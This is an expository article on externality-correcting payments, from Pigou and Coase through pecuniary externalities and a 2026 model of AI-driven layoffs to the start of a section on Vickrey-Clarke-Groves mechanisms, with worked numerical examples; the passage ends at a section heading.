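# Externality-correcting payments: charging each agent for its estimated effect on others

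## The idea and a worked example

An externality-correcting payment is a charge or subsidy to an agent for the effect its action has on everyone else. Congestion charges on drivers and taxes on carbon emissions are examples, as are the payment rules of certain auctions. The idea goes back to the British economist Arthur Pigou, who argued early in the twentieth century for taxing activities that harm third parties. From the 1960s, economists studied a harder version of the problem, in which the body that sets the payment lacks the agents' knowledge of their own costs and benefits.

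An externality is an effect of one agent's action on others that the agent does not take into account when choosing. A driver who joins a full road has no reason to consider the delay to the cars behind. A beekeeper whose bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard has no reason to consider that benefit, and so keeps too few bees. Helbling (2017), in *Externalities*, attributes the problem to a gap between private and social costs or returns, which may make market outcomes inefficient.

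### Terms and assumptions

The centre is whoever sets and collects the payments. It may be a regulator, an auctioneer, a network operator or a firm's headquarters. In *Incentive-based Decentralization*, Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987) allow it to be only a referee and clearing house for a contract that the agents drew up among themselves. An agent's private information is what it knows about its own benefits or costs that the centre does not. This is the main reason for using payments, since a centre that knew everything could order the right actions.

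Pratt and Zeckhauser give a small example. An upstream firm discharges waste into a river, causing a downstream firm damage that is uniformly distributed between 1 and 2. Treating the waste halves the damage. Treatment costs the upstream firm between 0 and 1, and only that firm knows the exact cost. Treatment saves the downstream firm 0.75 on average, so the centre offers the upstream firm 0.75 to treat the waste. The upstream firm then treats it whenever its cost is below 0.75, which is the best anyone could do without better information about the damage, and the centre never needs to know the cost.

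The offer works because both firms measure everything in money. Economists call a payoff quasilinear when it equals the money value of the outcome plus whatever money the agent receives. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes this as an assumption that is fairly reasonable in many circumstances. If it holds, payments between agents don't change the total, so the best outcome for the group can be defined as the one with the largest sum of values, regardless of who pays whom. The assumption also makes a unit of money count the same for every agent, which is hard to accept when some agents are rich and others poor.

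### The central identity

"Pay each agent the total benefit to all other parties of his action" is how Pratt and Zeckhauser put the rule. The algebra behind it is short. Let vᵢ(d) be the money value of outcome d to agent i, and let W(d) be the sum of these values over all agents. Suppose the payments leave agent i with

uᵢ(d) = vᵢ(d) + (the sum of everyone else's values at d) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ is any amount that agent i's own choice cannot change. The first two terms add up to W(d). Now hold the behaviour of the others fixed and compare two choices open to agent i, one leading to outcome d and the other to d′. Since hᵢ is the same in both cases,

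uᵢ(d) − uᵢ(d′) = W(d) − W(d′).

When the agent switches, it and the group gain the same amount, so the agent's best choice is also best for the group.

The term hᵢ does not affect the agent's incentive, but it determines who ends up with the money. If hᵢ is zero, the centre has to pay each agent the total value that all the others receive. If hᵢ is the others' value in some benchmark case, the payment equals the change in their value that the agent causes relative to that benchmark. On the river, the centre could charge the upstream firm 0.75 for not treating instead of paying it 0.75 for treating. The firm would treat in the same cases, but it would be 0.75 poorer whether or not it treated.

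Because the identity holds the others' behaviour fixed, it only predicts what happens when one agent changes its choice alone. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent gains by making such a change. If every agent faces a payment of this form, the group's best outcome is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that changed its choice alone could not raise W and so could not raise its own payoff. But a Nash equilibrium may not be the group's best outcome. Suppose two firms must each pick a technical standard, and each gains 10 if both pick A, 6 if both pick B and nothing if they differ. If the other firm's gain is added to each firm's payoff, both firms picking B is still an equilibrium, because a firm that switches to A alone reduces the total from 12 to zero. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2024) rules out such cases by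 assuming that the social cost function is strictly convex, so that it has a single lowest point, and that each set of charges has one equilibrium. Under those conditions, it proves that an equilibrium in which each player pays its own externality is the social optimum.

A dominant strategy is a choice that is best for an agent whatever the others do, so the agent doesn't need to predict their choices. At a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each agent's choice is best only if the others also play their equilibrium strategies. The standard example of a dominant strategy, which Nisan works through, comes from an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Someone who values the item at 10 can do no better than bid 10, because their bid determines only whether they win, while someone else's bid sets the price.

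The identity does not specify how the centre learns the others' values. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, compared ways to address this in a firm whose head coordinates semi-independent divisions. The head could pay managers a wage only for making the right decision, but would then have to know every right decision. Profit-sharing requires knowing only the firm's total profit, but it spreads the cost of one manager's mistake over all the others. In Groves's scheme, each division keeps its own profit, receives the profit that the head expects the other divisions to make given their messages, and pays a constant, which Groves likened to a franchise price. The head can calculate this payment without knowing whether the messages are accurate, and the payment gives managers a reason to send accurate messages.

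### Two users of a shared service

Organisations often share facilities whose costs their users must cover between them; Chen (2003) mentions computing, secretarial support and laboratories. In this example, two users share a non-profit service. Running X units costs X² in total, so the average cost per unit is X, which the service charges as its unit price. User 1 takes x₁ units and user 2 takes x₂, so X = x₁ + x₂. Each user gets a benefit of 20x − x²/2 from using x units. The first unit is worth a little under 20, and each further unit is worth about one less than the one before.

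Left alone, user 1 maximises 20x₁ − x₁²/2 − x₁(x₁ + x₂). The marginal benefit of use is 20 − x₁. The marginal cost to user 1 is the current price, x₁ + x₂, plus x₁, because using more raises the price of every unit user 1 already takes. User 1 therefore chooses x₁ so that 20 = 3x₁ + x₂. User 2's problem is symmetric, so each user takes 5 units at a price of 10. Each user's net benefit is 37.5, and total welfare is 75.

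The marginal cost to the two users together is 2X. Total welfare is greatest where 20 − x₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂), with the same condition for user 2, which gives 4 units each and total welfare of 80. The excess is not specific to these numbers. In *Commons with Increasing Marginal Costs*, Moulin and Crès (2000) study services that come in indivisible units and find that charging average cost when marginal cost rises leads to inefficient overproduction.

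At the margin, user 1's use adds 2x₁ + x₂ to its own payment and 2x₁ + 2x₂ to the pair's total payment. The difference, x₂, is the externality. One more unit of use by user 1 raises the price by 1, and user 2 pays that extra 1 on every unit it takes. Laffont (2018), the entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines externalities as effects that do not work through the price system. This effect does work through a price, but it counts as an externality here because no seller keeps the increase, and user 2's extra payment covers a cost that user 1 caused.

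Now let the centre charge each user its own use times the other's use times the slope of the price, which is 1. User 1's payoff becomes

20x₁ − x₁²/2 − x₁(x₁ + x₂) − x₁x₂,

and its best choice satisfies 20 = 3x₁ + 2x₂. With the matching condition for user 2, the only solution is 4 units each. The central identity is at work here, since the payoff above equals total welfare minus 20x₂ − x₂²/2 − x₂², an expression in which x₁ does not appear. The result is a Nash equilibrium and no more than that. User 1's best choice is 4 if user 2 takes 4, but 5⅓ if user 2 takes 2.

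| | Units each | Unit price | Payoff each | Charges collected | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No charge | 5 | 10 | 37.5 | 0 | 75 |
| With the charge | 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 | 80 |

Both users are worse off than before unless they get some of the 32 back, but the obvious way to return it, splitting it equally, undoes the scheme. Each user pays x₁x₂, so half of what the centre collects equals that user's own charge. The refund cancels the charge, and use returns to 5.

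To compute the charge, the centre needs two meter readings and the slope of the price. It doesn't need the figure 20, which only the users know. Maheshwari and colleagues define the externality as marginal social cost minus the player's own marginal cost, so user 1's benefit appears in both terms and cancels. They point to energy systems where each player's private cost depends only on its own consumption, and where the operator can set the charge from the public cost alone. If both users' 20 became 30, the same formula would lead them to the new optimum of 6 units each. The formula assumes that the price is linear. If it were curved, the centre should charge user 1 for the full rise in user 2's bill, since multiplying by the slope would no longer give the right incentive.

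### Three quantities under one name

Economists use "the externality" to mean several quantities, which differ in size and in what the centre must know to calculate them. In the example, these are 4 per unit, 5 per unit and a lump sum of 26⅔.

The figure of 4 is the marginal harm at the optimum, meaning the harm that one more unit taken by either user does to the other when both take 4 units. A fixed charge at this rate is a Pigouvian tax, and it brings both users to 4 units. But to find the rate, the centre must solve for the optimum, which requires knowing the users' benefit functions, including the 20. If the centre wrongly believed the 20 to be 30, it would set the tax at 6. Each user would then take 3.5 units, and welfare would be 78.75, which is below the optimum but still better than with no tax.

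Before any charge, each user takes 5, so marginal harm is 5 per unit. The centre can compute this from observed use and the slope of the price. A permanent tax of 5 would be too high, because it would push use down to 3.75, below the optimum of 4. A current-impact charge avoids this because the centre recomputes it as behaviour changes. When use falls to 3.75, the charge falls to 3.75 per unit, each user takes just over 4, and further rounds bring use closer to 4. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that if such a process settles, it settles at the optimum, given the convexity and uniqueness conditions above. Guaranteeing that it settles requires further conditions.

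The payments work only if observation reveals the harm. In the shared service, the harm appears on the other user's bill. Pratt and Zeckhauser describe a polluter that can predict the health effects of its emissions on a given day, while neither the victims nor the centre can. No payment based on the polluter's reports and actions will then produce the efficient result, because a polluter with the same treatment costs will choose the same report and action whatever harm it foresees.

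The lump sum of 26⅔ is the others' total utility without the agent, minus their total utility with it. *VCG*, a set of lecture slides from the University of British Columbia, gives this formula, which is the Clarke payment of auction theory. If user 2 had the service alone, it would take 6⅔ units and have a payoff of 66⅔. When it shares the service at the optimum, its payoff before any charges is 40. Of the difference, 16 comes from the higher price on the 4 units that user 2 still takes, which is also the amount that the charge in the table collects from user 1. The other 10⅔ is what user 2 loses by cutting its use from 6⅔ units to 4.

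The centre cannot measure that last number, because it depends on what user 2 would do, and how much user 2 would benefit, in a situation that never occurs. Working that out requires knowing user 2's private benefits. The centre can ask user 2 about them, but then it needs a reason to believe the answer.

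## Pigou's tax and Coase's objection, 1912 to 1972

A per-unit tax requires a meter and a rate, but no reports from the agents. Pigou made the case for such taxes in *Wealth and Welfare* (1912), which he revised as *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Most of his analysis of externalities is in the first book, but Medema (2020) notes that the second influenced the later literature more because more people read it.

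### Private and social net product

Pigou compared two measures of what the last unit of investment in an activity yields: the private net product, which is what it brings the investor, and the social net product, which is what it brings everyone, minus any harm. In *A.C. Pigou's Wealth and Welfare*, McLure (2012) considers this distinction the most lasting contribution of Pigou's book to the study of market failure. Investors move resources towards the highest private return, so private net products tend to become equal across activities. But national income is greatest when social net products are equal. Where the two measures differ, self-interested investors put too much into some activities and too little into others.

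Most of the gaps that interested later economists involve third parties. Pigou gives a long, miscellaneous list of examples in *The Economics of Welfare*. A lighthouse helps ships that cannot easily be charged a toll, and a lamp at a private door lights the street. Some effects are harmful, as when a landowner who preserves game lets rabbits overrun a neighbour's land, or when motorists wear out the roads. Pigou also discusses tenants who neglect a farm as their lease runs out, but a landlord and tenant can write a better lease. The landowner and his neighbour have no contract to improve, so Pigou turns to the state, which can close the gap with a bounty or a tax. He could cite existing taxes, such as the special duties on alcohol and the British petrol duty that paid for roads.

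Pigou gave no formula for the rate. He also didn't think taxes and bounties were always enough, and wanted town councils to control building directly. His book is less closely linked to later policy than the name "Pigouvian tax" suggests. *A History of Pricing Pollution* points to a thirty-year gap in discussion of applying his idea, and argues that early proposals for pricing pollution drew more on work on common property and natural resources.

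### The rate and the refund

The modern rule takes a few lines to derive. Let B(x) be a factory's profit from emitting x units of smoke, before any tax, and let H(x) be the harm to others. Suppose that each further unit adds less profit than the one before and at least as much harm. The group's total, B(x) − H(x), is then greatest at the amount x* where

B′(x*) = H′(x*).

A factory that pays a tax of t per unit maximises B(x) − tx, so it stops where B′(x) = t. It stops at x* only if t = H′(x*). The right rate is therefore the harm done by the last unit at the optimum, which is usually less than the harm done by the last unit today. *The Use of Standards and Prices for Protection of the Environment* (Baumol and Oates, 1971) gives the example of a factory whose output now does 50 cents of damage per unit. The damage would fall to 20 cents once the factory had fitted smoke controls and made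 all other worthwhile changes, so the correct tax is 20 cents.

Plott, in *Externalities and Corrective Taxes*, criticised Pigou and others for assuming that the tax should fall on a factory's output, when in general it should fall on its smoke. A tax on output gives the factory no reason to burn cleaner fuel.

For the two users of the shared service, the rule sets a tax of 4 per unit, which leads each to use 4 units. Each pays 16 and keeps 24, the same as under the earlier charge. If the centre returns 16 to each user as a fixed sum, each has 40.

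The way in which the centre returns the money affects how much the users take:

| What happens to the revenue | Units each | Payoff each |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 5 | 37.5 |
| Tax of 4, centre keeps the revenue | 4 | 24 |
| Tax of 4, each user receives a fixed 16 | 4 | 40 |
| Tax of 4, users split the revenue equally | 4.5 | 39.375 |
| Tax of 4, each user gets its own tax back | 5 | 37.5 |

When the users split the revenue equally, user 1 gets back 2 of every 4 it pays. Its effective tax is then only 2, so it uses too much. A fixed refund avoids this because, like the term hᵢ in the central identity, it doesn't depend on what user 1 does.

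The drawback of the fixed refund is that the centre must forecast the revenue. If it promises 16 and collects 14, it has to find the difference elsewhere. It could instead pay each user the tax that the other has paid. Refunds then equal revenue at any level of use, and user 1 still cannot raise its refund by using more, as long as user 2's choice doesn't respond to user 1's. In large groups, even an equal split weakens the incentive very little, because each payer gets back only a tiny share of its own tax. A government can therefore return carbon tax revenue in equal shares to millions of households and keep nearly all of the tax's incentive.

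### Choosing a standard instead

Like the figure of 4, any such rate depends on private benefits and costs as well as on the harm, and Baumol and Oates thought that even the harm was mostly impossible to estimate. A polluter may affect a great many people, and much of the damage is to health or to the look of a place, which are hard to value in money. The centre would also need to estimate this damage under conditions that nobody has yet seen. Baumol and Oates considered a current-impact charge instead, but they doubted that authorities could repeat such difficult calculations often, and saw no guarantee that the revisions would lead to the optimum.

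Their own proposal does not require measuring damage. A public authority picks a standard, such as a maximum sulphur dioxide content for a city's air, and sets a uniform tax on emissions. If the air still fails to meet the standard, the authority raises the tax. It only has to measure pollution and does not need to see any firm's accounts.

The tax meets the standard at the lowest total cost. Each firm cuts its emissions until removing another unit would cost more than the tax, so the cost of removing one more unit ends up equal at every firm, and shifting cuts between firms can't save money. Suppose two factories emit 10 tonnes each, and removing z tonnes costs the first z²/2 and the second 9z²/2. Ordering each factory to halve its emissions costs 12.5 + 112.5 = 125. A tax of 9 per tonne leads the first to cut 9 tonnes and the second to cut 1, for the same total reduction at a cost of 45.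 In the one real comparison that Baumol and Oates cite, a uniform tax would have achieved a given water quality for about half the cost of direct controls. The result assumes that firms produce their output as cheaply as they can, even if they don't maximise profit, and that a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from.

The proposal does not ensure that the standard is the right one. In the shared service, a standard of 8 units in total leads the centre to a tax of 4 and the full welfare of 80. A standard of 9 leads to a tax of 2 and only slightly lower welfare, 78.75. But a standard of 6 leads to a tax of 8 and welfare of 75, the same as doing nothing, and any stricter standard is worse. Baumol and Oates accepted this. They recommended standards only where the evidence shows that the harm is serious and that reducing it is fairly cheap. In those cases, they thought it perverse to reject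 the method for missing the exact optimum.

### Coase's case

A deeper objection had come a decade earlier. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, Coase (1960) argued that economists were wrong to ask how to restrain a factory that harms its neighbours, because restraining the factory harms its owner. In one of his examples, a confectioner's machinery disturbed a doctor in the consulting room next door. There would have been no disturbance without the machinery, or if the doctor had built the room elsewhere, so identifying who "caused" the harm doesn't settle who should change. Coase thought the decision should depend on which arrangement produces the most in total.

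Coase then showed that, if bargaining costs nothing, the two sides will reach that arrangement themselves. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy another $3 of crops. If the law makes the rancher pay for damage, he will keep the third steer only if it is worth more than $3 to him after his other costs. If he doesn't have to pay, the farmer will offer him up to $3 to give up the steer, which he loses by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 in either case, so the herd is the same size and the law determines only who pays whom.

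Coase called the assumption that bargaining costs nothing very unrealistic. People have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain is worth, the parties keep the rights the law gave them. The choice is then between imperfect arrangements, and Coase counted regulation and doing nothing among them. He thought economists generally overrated regulation, but conceded that it could well help with smoke, which affects many people.

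Coase argued against the tax itself with a numerical example. A factory's smoke does $100 of damage a year. A device that stops the smoke costs $90 a year, but the residents could avoid the damage for $40 by moving or taking precautions. If the factory must pay a tax of $100, it installs the device, which leaves the residents no reason to act. Society then spends $90 on a problem it could have solved for $40. He concluded that a tax on the factory would need a second tax on the residents, equal to the costs their presence imposes on the factory.

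Making the injurer compensate the victims can do even more damage. Pigou's example was railway engines whose sparks set fire to nearby woods. Coase pointed out that British railways mostly escaped liability because Parliament had authorised them to run steam engines, so the supposed market failure was the result of a law. He then considered what would happen if the railway had to pay for every burnt crop. Farmers would no longer care whether their crops burned or were sold, so they would plant closer to the line. In his figures, the losses double and the railway shuts down, even though running it without liability would add $20 a year to the value of total production.

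### Many victims, and what bargainers hide

In *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities*, Baumol (1972) defended the tax for the case of many victims. He held that the injurer should pay it and that the victims should be neither taxed nor compensated. The reason is easiest to see in symbols. Let the factory emit s units of smoke, and let resident j spend aⱼ on avoiding it and still suffer harm hⱼ(s, aⱼ). The group's total is

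B(s) − the sum over all residents of [hⱼ(s, aⱼ) + aⱼ].

For any given amount of smoke, the best aⱼ minimizes hⱼ + aⱼ. This sum is also what resident j loses, so a resident who receives no compensation already has the right incentive to move away or shut the windows. Full compensation would remove that incentive, as it did for the farmers by the railway. Freeman found that the need for compensation depends on whether victims can control, at no cost, how much of the harmful substance reaches them. For example, a landowner who can refuse a load of waste will accept it only if paid.

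This also answers much of Coase's worry about newcomers who raise the factory's tax bill by moving in. The extra tax is a transfer to the state, not a loss to the group. Near the optimum, if the newcomer's arrival leads the factory to cut its smoke slightly, the cut costs the factory about as much as it saves the other residents. The remaining loss is the harm to the newcomer, who bears it.

Coase's $100 example still poses a problem, but in a different form. In the best outcome the residents have moved and the smoke harms nobody, so the tax rate given by the rule is zero, not $100. With no tax, the factory smokes and the residents choose to move at a cost of $40, which is efficient. But a second outcome is also stable. If the residents are still there, smoke would do $100 of damage, a tax at that rate makes the factory install the device, and clean air gives the residents no reason to leave.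 This is the same trap as the two firms stuck on the worse technical standard. An authority that looks only at current damage will end up in it, which is why Baumol and Oates drew on Coase's illustrations when they doubted that repeatedly revising a tax would always reach the optimum. To avoid the trap, the authority must know what it would cost the victims to move.

Bargaining also has problems. Baumol and Oates could not imagine everyone in a metropolitan area negotiating over smog, and each resident would prefer that the others paid the polluter. *Instruments for Environmental Policy* adds that bargaining strategies can prevent efficient outcomes even in small groups. Coase knew that a rancher might enlarge his herd to be paid more for reducing it, but he treated such manoeuvres as preliminaries that did not affect the final result.

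When the parties have private information, their bargaining manoeuvres can change the result. Suppose the upstream firm's cost of treating its waste is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and treatment would save the downstream firm 0.75 on average. If the upstream firm has the right to pollute and the downstream firm can make one offer, an offer of p succeeds with probability p and then gains the downstream firm 0.75 − p, so its best offer is 0.375. The upstream firm accepts only if its cost is below 0.375, so the deal fails in half of the cases in which it should go through, even though there are only two parties and talking costs them nothing. A centre that isn't trying to keep part of the gain can offer the full 0.75, and the waste is then treated in all of those cases.

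### A polluter with market power

Pigou's rule and Coase's examples both assume competition. James Buchanan pointed out in *External Diseconomies, Corrective Taxes, and Market Structure* (1969) that a monopolist already produces too little, to keep its price up, and that a tax on its pollution makes it produce even less. Suppose a monopolist can sell q units at a price of 20 − q, and each unit costs 4 to make and does 4 of harm to third parties. The best output is 12, where the price equals the full cost of 8. With no tax, the monopolist produces 8 units and total welfare is 64. A tax of 4, equal to the harm, cuts output to 6 and welfare to 54.

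If the harm is 12 per unit, the best output is 4, but the same monopolist produces 8. A tax of 12 cuts its output to 2 and raises welfare from 0 to 6. Goel and Hsieh (1997), in *Market structure, pigouvian taxation, and welfare*, also find that taxing a polluting monopolist can help if the distortion from its market power is small.

The central identity explains the failure. A monopolist's output affects its buyers as well as its neighbours, and a tax equal to the pollution damage charges it only for the effect on its neighbours. The best tax rate is the harm minus the gap between price and marginal revenue at the best output. This gives the polluting firm a subsidy of 8 per unit in the first case and a tax of 8 per unit in the second. To calculate either figure, the centre has to know the demand for the product as well as the damage.

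## When a change in other people's prices should be charged, 1931 to 2026

When a new bakery starts buying flour, the price of flour rises slightly and every other bakery pays more. The new bakery has no reason to consider this effect, so it causes an externality as defined so far. But economists generally hold that it should not be charged for raising the price.

Jacob Viner distinguished two types of external effect in 1931, and Tibor Scitovsky developed the distinction in 1954. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) give the usual definitions in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*. An externality is technological if one agent's action directly affects another's utility or profit, as when smoke dirties a laundry's sheets. It is pecuniary if the action affects others only by changing the prices they face, as when one buyer's purchases raise the price of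 flour for others.

### Why the price change cancels

Suppose that at price p, bakers buy D(p) sacks of flour and millers supply S(p). If the price rises by a small amount dp, the bakers pay D(p)dp more and the millers receive S(p)dp more. The effect on the two groups together is

[S(p) − D(p)]dp = 0,

because the market clears where D(p) = S(p). If bakers buy 1,000 sacks and the price rises by one cent, they lose $10 and the millers gain $10.

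The bakers also buy a little less and the millers produce a little more, but these adjustments hardly matter when the price change is small. A baker who buys one sack fewer saves about what it was worth to the bakery, and a miller who produces one more spends about what it sells for. This is an application of the envelope theorem, since someone who has already chosen the best quantity gains or loses almost nothing from a slight change in it.

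The other bakers are still worse off, and a government might want to help them. But charging the new bakery for their loss would stop it from buying some flour that is worth more to it than it costs to mill. Greenwald and Stiglitz note that the cancellation depends on buyers and firms taking prices as given, supply equaling demand, and all profits going to people within the economy.

### The two users at a marginal-cost price

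The two users of the shared service, whose total cost is X², paid the average cost, X. Now suppose a seller runs the service and charges the marginal cost, 2X. A price-taking user ignores the effect of its own demand on the price, so user 1 chooses x₁ where 20 − x₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂). Each user takes the efficient 4 units at a price of 16, without any corrective charge. Total welfare is 80, of which each user gets 8 and the seller gets 64.

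One more unit taken by user 1 raises the price by 2, which costs user 2 an extra 8 on its 4 units. The seller receives that 8, so there is nothing to correct. If the centre nevertheless charges each user twice the other's use for every unit, user 1's condition becomes

20 − x₁ = 2(x₁ + x₂) + 2x₂.

Use falls to 20/7, or about 2.86 units each, and welfare falls to 73.5. The mistake does more harm in a larger group. With 100 such users, the charge would cut use to about half the efficient level and welfare by about a quarter. Some auctions do make a firm pay for its effect on other bidders, but that payment replaces a price instead of being added to one.

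With only two users, each would probably notice that its own demand moves the price. A price-anticipating user allows for this, so user 1 maximises 20x₁ − x₁²/2 − 2x₁(x₁ + x₂), which gives 20 = 5x₁ + 2x₂. Each again takes 2.86 units, this time to keep the price down, much as a monopolist restricts output to keep its price up. A subsidy can correct this. When each user takes 4 units, one more unit from user 1 raises the price by 2 on all 8 units. The seller gains 16 and user 2 loses 8, so the others gain 8 in total, and a subsidy of 8 per unit brings both users back to 4. The problem nearly disappears in large groups. With 100 users, each would hold back by only about 1%.

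Under average-cost pricing, by contrast, no seller gains from the higher price. At 8 units in total, one more unit for user 1 costs 16 to provide but adds only 12 to user 1's own bill. User 2 pays the other 4, which is what user 1 should be charged.

| Unit price | Users' behaviour | Units each without correction | Total welfare | Correction per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost, X | Price-taking | 6.67 | 44.4 | Tax of 8 |
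| Average cost, X | Price-anticipating | 5 | 75 | Tax of 4 |
| Marginal cost, 2X | Price-taking | 4 | 80 | None |
| Marginal cost, 2X | Price-anticipating | 2.86 | 73.5 | Subsidy of 8 |

In all four cases, user 1's demand raises the price user 2 pays. A centre that knows only the meter readings and the slope of the price therefore cannot tell whether to tax, subsidise or do nothing. It also needs to know how the price compares with marginal cost, and whether users allow for their own effect on the price.

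### Distorted prices and omitted sellers

If a price differs from marginal cost, the envelope argument fails, because people who buy a little more or less of the good change total welfare. Greenwald and Stiglitz show that if an economy has one existing tax that the government cannot change, a small tax on a substitute for the taxed good raises welfare, as does a small subsidy on a complement. Suppose the government taxes coffee, although coffee harms nobody. People drink too little of it, since the last cup is worth more to them than it costs to produce. A small tax on tea leads some of them to switch back to coffee. Price changes also affect total welfare when there are monopoly prices or uncorrected pollution, because prices again differ from the full marginal cost.

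Price changes also matter if the centre leaves the sellers out of its welfare total. Suppose the seller in the marginal-cost example is a foreign company, and the centre cares only about the two users. Together they pay 2X², so another unit costs them 4X jointly, and they do best by taking only 2.22 units each. If the centre returns any charges to them as fixed sums, each ends up with 22.2 instead of 8. The charge of twice the other's use, which was a mistake before, leads price-anticipating users to this quantity by making them act as a buyers' cartel. The seller's profit falls from 64 to 19.8, and total welfare, including that profit, falls from 80 to 64.2.

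### Missing information and missing insurance

Greenwald and Stiglitz's main result concerns economies in which people lack information or cannot insure against some risks, which they say covers all economies in practice. They ask whether a small tax could make everyone better off. To test this, they imagine a government that introduces the tax and gives each household just enough money to keep it as well off as before. If the government has money left over, the original outcome was inefficient. Starting from an economy without taxes, the price effects cancel, and the money left over per unit of tax is

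(the sum of changes in firms' profits caused by z) − (the sum of extra spending that households need because of z).

Here z stands for anything other than current prices that affects a household's utility or a firm's profit, such as smoke or the average quality of the goods on sale.

In one application, firms hire from a pool of workers and know only the pool's average ability. If more able workers respond more strongly to pay, a small wage subsidy draws more of them into the pool. Every employer then gains from the higher average, an effect no worker considered when deciding whether to join. The workers have already weighed what they give up by joining, so the gain to employers is the net gain. The government can therefore judge the subsidy by sampling the pool's average ability, without learning any individual's ability.

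Insurance gives a similar result. Insurers cannot see how careful each customer is, so premiums depend on the average level of care. A customer who takes more care lowers everyone's premium but gets almost none of the benefit. Greenwald and Stiglitz conclude that governments should subsidise goods that reduce insured losses, such as fire extinguishers, and tax those that increase them, such as alcohol. The gain from a small tax equals the fall in expected insurance payouts. These taxes do not help if insurers can base each premium on all the purchases that affect care.

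When people cannot insure against a risk at all, a price change can matter even though one side gains as much money as the other loses. Lee and Zeckhauser's *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* (1982) made this point earlier; contingent claims are contracts, such as insurance, that pay out only if a particular event happens. In Greenwald and Stiglitz's model, households decide how much of a good to store before they know what will happen, then trade at prices that depend on what happens and how much everyone stored. If they could insure fully, they would trade claims in advance until everyone placed the same value, in today's money, on an extra dollar after any given event. Without that insurance, buyers and sellers may value the dollar differently.

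Suppose a drought forces herders to sell 10 animals, and a dollar during the drought is worth three times as much to herders as to buyers. If the price falls by $1 per animal, herders lose $10 and buyers gain $10, but the herders' loss matters three times as much. A herder who stores too little fodder has to sell more animals, which lowers the price and hurts the other herders more than it helps buyers. Quasilinear utility rules out this net harm because it makes a dollar worth the same to everyone, whatever happens.

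Greenwald and Stiglitz show that some tax would almost always improve matters, but it may be hard to find because the government has to know how the tax would change quality, care or future prices. The government may also be unable to tell which households to compensate. If there are M classes of consumer and it doesn't know who belongs to which, it generally needs more than M taxable goods to leave no class worse off.

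### Firms that automate

*The AI Layoff Trap* (March 2026), by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, proposes a Pigouvian tax for an effect that works through spending. When a firm replaces workers with AI, those workers have less to spend, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms.

In the model, N identical firms each have the same number of tasks. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. A displaced worker recovers a share η of the lost income, and workers spend a share λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore reduces spending on those products by

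ℓ = λ(1 − η)w.

The firms share total spending equally, so the firm that automates the task bears only ℓ/N of this loss. Automation also has an integration cost of kα²/2 per task, averaged over all the firm's tasks, where α is the share it automates. Each firm does best by choosing

α = (s − ℓ/N)/k.

This is a dominant strategy because it does not depend on the other firms' choices. The firms' joint profit is highest at α = (s − ℓ)/k. A tax of ℓ(1 − 1/N) per automated task leads each firm to choose this α, because it charges the firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals.

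For example, suppose there are 10 firms with w = 100, c = 40, λ = 0.5, η = 0.2 and k = 100, so that s = 60 and ℓ = 40. Each firm automates 56% of its tasks, although their joint profit would be highest at 20%. Profit per task is 4.48 lower at 56% than with no automation, and would be 2 higher at 20%. A tax of 36 per automated task leads every firm to choose 20%. If the government keeps the revenue, profit per task is 5.2 lower than with no automation, which is worse for the firms than no tax. If it returns the revenue as a fixed refund, they get the full gain of 2.

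The tax authority has to observe how much each firm automates and estimate wages, spending habits and how much income displaced workers recover. It doesn't need to know the firms' savings or integration costs, because every automated task does the same harm.

Falk and Tsoukalas find that several other policies do not close the gap. A proportional tax on profits scales down a firm's entire profit, so the best α stays the same. A universal basic income raises spending by a fixed amount that no firm's choice affects. Retraining helps by raising η. If only M of the N firms agree to limit automation, they still automate too much. In the example, an agreement among five firms would reduce their automation only to 40%, and each member would gain by breaking it.

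The result holds only if displaced workers do not recover their full income. If they move into better-paid jobs, firms automate too little, and the correct tax becomes a subsidy. The gap also narrows if owners spend their profits on the industry's products, but in the example firms would still automate 50% of their tasks if owners spent two-thirds of their profits this way. If AI produces more per task than a worker, firms also automate to take sales from each other, and the tax has to be higher. The model has one industry and one period, and a tax in a single country could push automation abroad. Falk and Tsoukalas describe a vulnerability and do not claim that the trap already exists, since layoffs are still too few for its effects to show.

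In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, Scott, a campaigner for basic income, accepts Falk and Tsoukalas's core idea but disputes their verdict on that policy. The verdict concerns only how much firms automate, and Falk and Tsoukalas say it does not cover every design. In Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, John Ganz objects that a tax is too mild for so deep a problem and wants social coordination of investment. In the model, however, the tax achieves everything that coordination among the firms could.

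Another objection concerns prices. In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, Albrecht was answering a different account of a spiral of layoffs and falling spending. He argued that prices fall as supply grows, so people buy more, which restrains the spiral. Prices also fall in Falk and Tsoukalas's model. In its basic version, AI produces as much per task as a worker does, so automation leaves total output unchanged. Lower spending on the same output reduces the price, and those who still buy the products gain what the firms lose in revenue. But the paper's welfare totals leave out this gain because they count only profits and workers' money incomes. The tax of 36 maximises the firms' joint profit rather than total welfare.

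The harm to workers gives a better reason for a tax. If a laid-off worker remains idle, the firm saves a wage of 100, but the economy gains only the worker's free time. The wage then exceeds the marginal cost of labor, and firms automate too much even if the lost sales cancel out. The rate of such a tax would depend on what displaced workers could produce elsewhere and how they value their free time, not on the number of firms or the workers' spending habits.

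## Payments computed from reports: Vickrey, Clarke and Groves, 1961 to 2004

A Pigouvian tax depends on benefits and costs that often only the agents know. The centre can ask them, but an agent has a reason to lie if its answer affects what it pays. In *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), the economist William Vickrey showed how a public agency could pay traders so that none of them would gain by lying.

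### The marketing agency

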